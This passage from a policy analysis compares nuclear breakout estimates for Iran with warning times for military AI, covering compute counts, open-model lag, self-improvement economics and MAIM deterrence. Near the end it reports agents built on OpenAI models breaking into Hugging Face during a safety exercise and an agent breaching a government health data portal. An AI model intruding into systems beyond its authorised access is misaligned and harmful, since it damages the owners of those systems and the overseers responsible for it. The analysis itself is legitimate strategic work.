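In 2015 the agencies assumed that Iran could produce the material and work on the bomb at the same time, so the two one-year periods overlap. Between then and 2025, breakout time fell by a factor of more than 50, but the time to build a bomb fell only by a factor of two to four. A government that watched only breakout time would have thought the danger was growing much faster than it was. If it watched only the time to build a bomb, it might have missed the material leaving for a hidden workshop, after which the remaining steps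 would be much harder to observe.

Slower production does not necessarily lengthen a breakout time. When the Institute for Science and International Security published its 12-day estimate in September 2023, Iran had slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock, but it still had plenty left. According to State Department officials, a return to the agreement would not have restored the full one-year breakout time either, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

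### How the calculation became a guess

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Institute estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at its three enrichment plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). If those had been Iran's only centrifuges, its enrichment capacity would have fallen to zero, and its breakout time would have become the time needed to build a new plant.

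The inspectors also left, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, puts the stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the strikes began. The agency says it can provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. It cannot count Iran's centrifuges either, because it lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021. It has therefore been uncertain about Iran's enrichment capacity for over four years longer than about the stock.

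In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) names other places where the uranium might be, including Fordow and two underground sites at or near Natanz. Iran's foreign minister has said that the uranium is under the rubble and that Iran has no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

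The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 still gave the stock as 440.9 kg, because nobody had been able to measure it again. Shortly before the 2025 war, Iran had told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but inspectors did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that on 18 November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, again called for gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. Iran refuses to resume normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks.

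The breakout formula is as reliable as it was in 2015, but the analyst now has to guess every number that goes into it, and the result depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose Iran has a hidden hall with 200 advanced centrifuges that can each do 5 SWU a year. If it can also get to its 60% enriched uranium, it could make enough material for one bomb in about 23 days. If it can get to only its 5% enriched uranium, it would need about 13 months, and if it had to start from natural uranium, more than five years. If there is no hidden hall, it would have to build one first.

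American agencies still estimate how long Iran would need to build a bomb. According to Reuters' sources, the estimate remained nine months to a year after the second round of attacks, which began in February 2026. Human sources and intercepted messages may support it, but outsiders cannot check it as they could check a breakout time based on published inspection data. The State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work, which suggests it wants more evidence than it has.

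### Does being close to a bomb deter rivals or invite attack?

A state has *latency* when it could build a weapon quickly but has not built one. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities, for its civilian power programme. Analysts disagree about whether latency makes a state safer.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that a state able to build a nuclear weapon can deter attack without having one. It can threaten to build the bomb if a rival attacks, and the rival can't be sure that it hasn't already done so. He thinks this works best when the state is otherwise showing restraint. Tristan Volpe, in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), finds a narrower advantage in bargaining. A state with too little capability has nothing to trade, and one with too much has trouble convincing anyone that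 it will stop short of a bomb.

The opposing argument is that a short breakout time gives rivals a reason to attack before they see a decision to build a bomb, since they may have no time to react afterwards. In 2025, for example, a public American assessment said that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon", but Israel and the United States attacked it that June.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when both countries were much further from a bomb than Iran was when Israel attacked it in 2025. Nobody has attacked Japan's nuclear facilities, though Japan may be closer to a bomb than any of those three countries was. Hostility, alliances and beliefs about a state's intentions therefore seem to matter more than breakout time. The record is also incomplete, because it would not show attacks that a state's ability to build a bomb quickly had deterred.

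### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

AI has no equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity" of 25 kg of U-235. That threshold is meaningful because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. AI systems for hacking, targeting and sonar design have no common minimum, and a small specialised model may be better for one of these jobs than a large general one. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but lawmakers chose that figure for regulation, and a model above it may be useless to an army.

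Because uranium cannot be copied, inspectors can track it by comparing what entered a plant with what left and investigating any difference. This accounting would not detect the copying of model weights, because the owner's records would still balance after a thief had copied the weights. A government can also run the same weights on as many computers as it has, whereas a kilogram of uranium can be used in only one bomb.

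AI has no counterpart to the IAEA either. In Iran, inspectors left behind a dated measurement of the uranium stock, so analysts can reason about what has happened since. No outside body has ever measured a rival's secret models in this way. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger before AGI is a long period in which states are uncertain about each other's capabilities. The dispute over Iran suggests that such a period could be hard to manage even with a much better starting record than exists for AI.

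The analogy holds quite well for latency. A state with 60% enriched uranium has done nearly all the work needed to make weapons-grade material, and a state with a strong commercial AI industry may likewise have done most of the work needed to build a military model, even if it never decided to seek that latency. As with Iran, analysts need to estimate the time to obtain the key ingredient separately from the time to build a usable weapon, since the first can fall to days while the second stays at months.

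### Could compute be the measured stock?

Compute is the best candidate, because outsiders can count many of the chips. They resemble centrifuges more than uranium, since they are equipment for doing work. The trained weights are closer to the enriched uranium, because they store the result. An analyst could then write a formula much like the one for enrichment:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed actually achieved)

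Suppose training a military model takes 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about 290 days, and a cluster of a million in 29.

The weak point is the number of operations needed, because it falls as algorithms improve. The work of enriching uranium from 60% to 90% does not change from year to year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued for two years, the same chips would need about 36 days instead of 290, with a range of about 10 to 88. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the uncertainty for a military skill would be even wider.

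The estimate would also be too long if the rival did not have to train a model from scratch. If it could adapt an existing model with a hundredth of the compute, the 290 days would fall to about three. If it stole a finished model, it would need no training time. Even a correct count of the chips would not show how many the armed forces could use.

Counting a rival's compute is therefore more useful for setting limits on what it can do than for predicting when a breakout will happen. If a rival has few chips at home and little access to chips abroad, it can't train a very large model quickly or run millions of copies of one. Even this conclusion depends on a complete count. American analysts did not have a complete count of Soviet uranium ore when they used it to forecast the first Soviet bomb.

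## How much warning time is plausible

Knowing what a rival could do helps a defender only if there is time to respond. *Usable warning time* is the time left before the rival can use the capability, after the defender has recognised the evidence and prepared a response. In months,

usable warning time = *D* − *R* − *L*

*D* is the time the rival needs to turn a trained model into a capability its forces can use. *R* is the time from the same starting point until the people watching the rival have enough evidence to act. *L* is the time the defender then needs to choose and prepare a response. A negative result means the response comes too late. Like nuclear breakout time, the result is a duration, not a probability.

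### Two illustrative cases

Suppose a rival needs 30 months to turn a model into a large force of autonomous drones, analysts have good evidence after 4 months, and the defender then takes 12 months to buy jammers and train crews. That leaves the defender 30 − 4 − 12 = 14 months to spare.

Now suppose a rival's hackers need only 3 months to turn a model into attacks on military networks, while analysts take 2 months to recognise the danger and the defender then takes another 4 to repair its systems. Since 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, the defender finishes 3 months too late.

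The table halves one number at a time.

| Change | Slow path (months) | Fast path (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −3 |
| Halve *D* | −1 | −4.5 |
| Halve *R* | 16 | −2 |
| Halve *L* | 20 | −1 |

On the slow path, *D* matters most, but the defender has little control over it. Of the two numbers the defender can control, *L* matters more on both paths. On the fast path, *L* alone is longer than *D*, so the defender would be a month late even with instant recognition. Better intelligence can't fix that, so the defender would need to have part of its response ready before the warning came.

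*R* and *L* also depend on which response the defender chooses. The defender might disconnect its most sensitive networks based on weaker evidence that is available after one month, and this might take only a week. On the fast path, it would then finish more than seven weeks before the attackers were ready.

### From a trained model to a usable capability

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, shows how much *D* depends on what counts as usable. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. Analysts in the Middle East were using its first software by December, eight months later. In February 2024, nearly seven years after the project began, an official at US Central Command said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped to pick targets for air strikes, in that case more than 85 in Iraq and Syria.

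In between, the army had to learn how to use Maven. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) how an army corps practised with it in repeated exercises from 2020. With about 20 people, the corps came to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. NATO got a version much faster. It said it took six months from stating its requirement to buying the system in March 2025, and it planned to start using it within another month. A rival that copies a working system could be similarly quick.

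Putting a newer model into an existing system should take even less time. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, was signed on 9 January and requires the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose future models. Seven showcase projects had six months to produce a first demonstration by their intended users.

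These are only targets, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that this was the department's third such strategy in about four years. The department does have access to commercial models, though. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* (2026) reports that a month before the strategy, the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring those models to its 3 million personnel. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on classified networks.

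Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 on a classified network. Those models had come out five to eight months earlier, so making models available within 30 days of public release would be much faster. A government that got a model while its developer was still using it internally could begin weeks before that release.

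A model on a classified network is not yet a fielded capability. The Cipher Brief (2026) asserts that armed forces take years, not months, to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, but offers no measurements. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear authority to act, and connections to systems not designed for AI. Maven took seven years, which supports his claim, but NATO's seven months show that the delay can be shorter once someone else has solved these problems.

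Hardware takes longer than software unless a country is already at war. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months through its Replicator programme, but two years later it had hundreds. Ukraine aimed to make a million drones in 2024 and said it had exceeded that target, but people piloted most of them.

### How long outsiders take to find out

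*R* is the hardest of the three to estimate because undiscovered secrets have no discovery date. Known cases range from a month to many years. The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview 30 days after its internal use began. Western governments took about 15 years to learn the extent of Biopreparat, and they needed a defector to do so.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough proxy for how long outsiders might not understand what a secret model can do. Once an open-weight model matches the secret one, anybody can test a system with those abilities.

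*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by developers of a machine-learning benchmark, describes one way to measure the lag between closed and open models. The analysts divided the scores on 17 tests into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after a closed model first reached each step an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached 4.3 months later. Epoch AI instead compares models on a single score that combines many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

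| Comparison | Lag of open models (months) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall, earlier study | 3 |
| Epoch AI, overall, since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |

The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers of open models train on material that resembles the public tests. Some of the lag may be measurement error, since evaluators often use outside hosting companies that may run Chinese models badly. It is also uncertain whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found the gap in hacking narrowing, while the 17-test comparison found the overall gap growing since January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in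 the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months for V4 in its own technical paper.

These figures are a poor guide to the lag behind a secret model for more basic reasons. Developers of open models can catch up with closed ones by distilling them, but they can't distill a model they have never heard of. The figures also leave out every advance that no open model has matched yet, and those gaps may turn out to be the longest. Finally, they cover only announced models. The security specialist Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models that are not publicly available.

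Noticing a rival's new model is also different from being able to match it. A well-placed spy could report the model in its first week, long before anyone could build an equal. Conversely, analysts might have an equally good model and still not know that the rival had put one into its command system. Four to ten months is a reasonable starting guess for *R* when outsiders have no inside source, but a good source could shorten it to one month and a careful rival could extend it to years.

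### How long a response takes

Patching is the fastest of the common responses, but large organisations still take months. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws attackers were known to be using. After a year, about 8% remained open. American civilian agencies normally get two weeks to fix newly listed flaws of this kind. Both periods start when a patch exists, so *L* for an unknown flaw would also include the time to find it and write the patch. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap between open-weight and frontier models in hacking leaves defenders less time to prepare.

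Training can be quick if people already have most of the skills. In early 2023 the US Army taught about 65 experienced Ukrainian air defenders to operate the Patriot system in ten weeks. Their country was at war, and a peacetime force learning to fight without its usual data links would probably take longer.

The time needed to buy equipment varies most. GAO found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. Urgent purchases can be much faster, as with the armoured trucks that protected American troops from roadside bombs in Iraq. Marine commanders asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005. The Pentagon made the trucks its top purchasing priority only in May 2007, and it had about 1,500 in Iraq by the end of that year. About 27 of the 34 months from request to delivery passed before the Pentagon's decision,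 so the manufacturers were not the main cause of delay.

### How fast the models are improving

A response can be ready on time but out of date if AI abilities have advanced while it was being prepared. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This *time horizon* was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

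*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent horizon values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At about four months per doubling, the horizon would grow eightfold during the 12-month response on the slow path. The defender therefore has to prepare for the model the rival will have at the end of the response, not the one that prompted the warning.

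All of these measurements have serious limits. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. Epoch's index has error bars so wide that the intervals for GPT-5 (150, with an interval of 146 to 158) and GPT-5.5 (158, with an interval of 155 to 166) overlap.

Epoch's direct comparison put the open-model lag at four months, but its trend of about 14 points a year, published in September 2026, implies a lag of about seven months, since open models trailed by 8 points on average. No one has measured how many points on the index correspond to a military advantage.

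### The dispute over self-improvement

All of these rates could become too low if AI began to speed up its own development. Croxton linked the forecasts of imminent superintelligence to a potential runaway loop in which AI speeds up research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Such a system would not necessarily cause runaway progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when acceleration would be *self-sustaining*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms produce better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if

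return to research × gain in research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimate the third term at 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each ECI point.

To see how close AI is to the threshold of 15% a point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% a point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% a point over the same span.

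Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is no more certain than the gain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the average gain of 9% a point. The recent gain could also be higher than the average. If the first eight points had raised productivity by a third and the last eight had tripled it, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop appears to be strengthening and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

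The qualitative evidence for acceleration is mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But new algorithms may need more compute to test, the easy improvements may run out, and progress may depend on data that AI can't produce. AI could also mainly accelerate work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, in which case it would speed up hacking much more than organising an army.

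On present evidence, the feedback is real but probably not yet self-sustaining. If it became self-sustaining, *D* for drones would shrink much less than *D* for software, because factories and training would still take time. The greater danger would be in *R*. When capability doubles every four months, an analyst whose information is four months old underestimates a rival's capability by a factor of two. If capability doubled every month, the same four-month delay would lead to an underestimate by a factor of 16.

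### A range for each route

The ranges below, in months, are judgments informed by the cases above but not calculated from them. The last column subtracts the midpoints of *R* and *L* from the midpoint of *D*. It assumes that the three errors are independent and so seldom all reach their extremes together.

| Route to advantage | *D* | *R* | *L* | Usable warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | −8 to 1 |
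| Faster command and targeting | 2–24 | 2–9 | 6–12 | −13 to 10 |
| Autonomous forces in large numbers | 24–48 | 3–12 | 12–24 | −4 to 25 |
| AI-accelerated weapons research | 60–120 | 12–48 | 24–60 | −21 to 57 |

In cyber operations, a defender that waits for a warning before preparing will probably be late. The range for targeting is wide mainly because *D* varies. A rival that has already connected its sensors and launchers might need two months to install a better model, while one that still has to build the connections might need two years.

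Drone fleets usually leave time for a response unless the rival builds them first and adds the model later. In that case *D* could fall to a few weeks, but analysts could have seen the factories before the model existed. That would make *R* negative and give the defender some of that time back. Weapons research has the widest range because analysts might miss a sonar project for years, and a navy might need just as long to replace whatever the new sonar could find.

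The three terms are not fully independent. For example, a rival that trains in secret probably lengthens both *R* and *D*. The defender can change *L* more easily than either, because it can buy decoys, rehearse disconnecting its networks and agree in advance who may order the response.

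## From warning to decision

Agreeing in advance who may order a response achieves little if the warning that person receives is too vague to act on. In a usable warning, analysts state what they think is happening, how likely they think it is, what evidence supports and contradicts their assessment, how much time is left, and what the leader can still do. The table compares a vague warning with a usable one for an invented case.

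| Part | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The rival is making worrying progress in military AI | The rival's cyber command is preparing to cut the data links that our air defences rely on |
| Probability | A serious possibility | 30%, up from 10% in August |
| Evidence for | Several sources | An informant describes rehearsals on a copy of our network, and two suppliers have found intruders |
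| Evidence against | None given | The informant has been wrong before, and the intruders may be criminals |
| Time left | Soon | One to four months |
| Actions still open | Stay vigilant | Repair the links (six weeks) or disconnect them (one day) |

The repairs might already be too late, and every week the leader waits for better evidence makes that more likely. She can disconnect the links at almost any time before the attack, but the air defences would work less well without them.

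Vague words can also hide a disagreement among the people who chose them. In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). American analysts now have a standard scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%.

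Analysts report their confidence in an estimate separately from the estimate itself. A 30% estimate that depends on one informant could become 5% or 80% when the next report arrives, so the leader may do best to order more collection. If the 30% comes from years of good coverage, it probably won't change much, and waiting for it to change wastes time.

On 22 June 2026, the leaders of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning about AI. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predict that frontier models will exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write. They urge businesses to cut unnecessary connections, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control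 over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They admit that none of these actions is new.

The agencies give no probability and no evidence. The trade publication CyberScoop noted that they cite no secret sources. It also took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of restricted frontier models would be widely available within the year, which the statement does not say. These gaps matter little for the advice to patch faster, which is worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. A power company deciding whether to take its control systems offline for a month would need much more information. Nobody will be able to score the forecast later because the agencies did not define what would count as a transformation.

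### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

Even a specific and accurate warning can fail to persuade. In the autumn of 2021 American and British intelligence concluded that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow in November to confront Russian officials. The two governments then published an unusual amount of their intelligence, including troop numbers, the name of a politician Moscow might install in Kyiv, and a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv and had to leave by road.

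French and German officials knew about the troops but doubted that Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but like the Israelis in 1973, who had also judged the military problem well, they misjudged the other side's leader.

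The Americans were also hard to believe because they had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003. European officials later complained that Washington had shared its conclusions more freely than its sources. An ally that can't examine the evidence has to decide how far to trust the country presenting it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a different reason to play down the danger in public. He said afterwards that warning his people would have cost the country $7 billion a month.

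The doubters still made some useful preparations. European governments had worked on sanctions with Washington for months and began imposing them within days. Drawing them up had few drawbacks, so even a government that put the chance of an invasion at 20% had good reason to take part.

American officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days, but it did not. They had judged Russia's intentions much better than its army's performance. That is a bad sign for warnings of a breakout, which depend mainly on estimating performance.

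Allies would also find it harder to check a warning about a secret AI model than one about tanks, which commercial satellites photographed every few days. The government issuing the warning could partly make up for this by publishing predictions that allies could soon check, as Washington did. It might name the brigade that will receive a new targeting system and the month training will start.

### Matching the response to the evidence

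Leaders have many options between ignoring a warning and starting a war. The probabilities below are illustrative and follow the earlier rule that the threshold for acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

| Response | Probability that might justify it | Cost if the alarm is false | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collection | 1–2% | Wasted effort, or a diplomatic row over a captured spy | Mostly |
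| Patching and searching networks | 5% | Some disruption, but safer networks | Seldom necessary |
| Direct questions to the rival | 10% | The rival learns part of what the defender knows | No |
| Dispersing forces | 15% | Money, and the rival may fear an attack | Yes, but the rival's reaction may not be |
| Restricting trade in chips | 40% | Lost sales, and the rival builds its own suppliers | Partly |
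| Sabotage or bombing | Over 80% | Possibly a war | No |

Asking to inspect a suspicious site can settle a false alarm. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Washington asked to see it, and after long negotiations an American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels poorly suited to a reactor. The same approach would work less well for AI, because visitors to a suspicious data centre would need to see records of who had used the computers, and the owner could withhold or falsify them.

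A government can also learn from how a rival refuses a request. If the rival offers a visit to one building but closes another, analysts know to look more closely at the closed one. But asking may prompt the rival to hide the evidence, so it is best to ask after collectors have gathered what they can.

### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Some strategists would threaten sabotage openly in the hope of never having to carry it out. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or would endanger them by losing control of it. Other states would therefore disable the project first, by covertly spoiling its training runs or, in the extreme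 case, by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from seeking dominance. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

Although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, MAIM threatens action before a rival's project succeeds rather than retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

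The threat works only if states can recognise such a project in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often couldn't. Governments would mostly watch chips, compute and data centres, but a rival might get ahead through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek's R1, but it is weaker than he suggests because DeepSeek had previewed the model two months before its release.

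He also argues that progress could come in bursts too fast for spies to report and leaders to consider. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some have several sites. This objection is weaker for the largest training runs than for the research behind them.

Finally, watching a rival this closely requires espionage, and a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably steal its methods too. The rival can't tell which the spy came for, so it would respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information meant to make its programme look less advanced.

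Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances could push states into attacking too early or by mistake, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, with or without MAIM. They say their proposals would reduce the danger because states would discuss what they will not tolerate, begin with mild sabotage as a signal, and eventually let each other verify what is happening in their data centres. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyber attack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

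This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the observation problem, but doesn't solve the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state would disrupt a project whenever it *perceives* an imminent threat, so a mistaken perception would also lead to disruption. Ambiguity about the power grid is easier to tolerate because everybody would notice a blackout, but a data centre where AI does all the research looks much the same from outside as one where it does half. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line as well as a credible threat.

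Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt the threat itself. Mazarr summarises their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to start one. A state might also race on in the hope of becoming too strong to attack. They predict "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They have also pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up.

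Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a state determined to continue might avoid the methods most likely to provoke sabotage, and would have to spend money on protection. They also rely on weaknesses that can be exploited without hundreds of bombs, such as lax security at laboratories and a fragile supply of chips. These factors could plausibly delay the state by some months, but that might not change who finishes first.

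Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence, keep up in AI, and above all make themselves harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. The dispute is partly about how fast superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one side total dominance. If he is wrong, the promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

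Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which makes surprise attack harder but also weakens warning, because a rival's analysts have less to see. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. A government could get much of the benefit of Mazarr's plan by leaving its data centres in plain view and protecting its power grid and military networks, which do not reveal how far its AI has advanced.

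CNAS recommends better tracking of AI inputs and performance thresholds, and a scenario exercise on what would lead Washington to try to halt a Chinese AGI project and how it would do so. The players would have to name the test score or amount of compute that would make them act, and might discover that they disagree. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. Beijing would find it hard to distinguish this preparation from spying for warning, which is Arnold's point about espionage.

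### How a false warning could start a war

In May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing about a dozen brigades near the Syrian border. The report was false, and historians still argue about why the Soviets sent it. Egypt's chief of staff flew to Damascus to check and found no such force. By then Egyptian troops were moving into Sinai, and President Nasser did not call them back. He demanded that UN peacekeepers leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June.

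A false warning of a breakout could take a similar course. Suppose that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, an example of Arnold's, and that American analysts mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. Washington hacks more Chinese laboratories and disperses its bombers. Beijing notices, fears an attack, moves its researchers to guarded sites and puts its missile units on alert.

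American analysts would now have two new and alarming observations. These should barely change the estimate, because a frightened China would do both things whether or not it was seeking a breakout. But an analyst who didn't know about the hacking, because another agency was running it in secret, would probably give them full weight. Someone with access to information about both sides therefore has to record the defender's moves alongside the rival's.

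Arnold describes how the spiral could end with each side feeling pressure to attack first, because it expects the other to attack if the other thinks superintelligence is close. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaders would attack. Many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

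### The US-China incident channel

Direct communication can prevent some of these misreadings. During the 1967 war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. The United States launched carrier aircraft to help it, and President Johnson used the new hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going, so that Soviet commanders would not think the Americans were joining the war.

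A runaway AI system could cause similar confusion. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents got into Chinese military networks through unknown flaws, Chinese analysts could easily mistake the accident for the start of a cyber breakout.

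The United States and China agreed at their summit in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In announcing the AI agreement, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's article of 28 September 2026 noted that the White House had given no starting date and that nobody had defined which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

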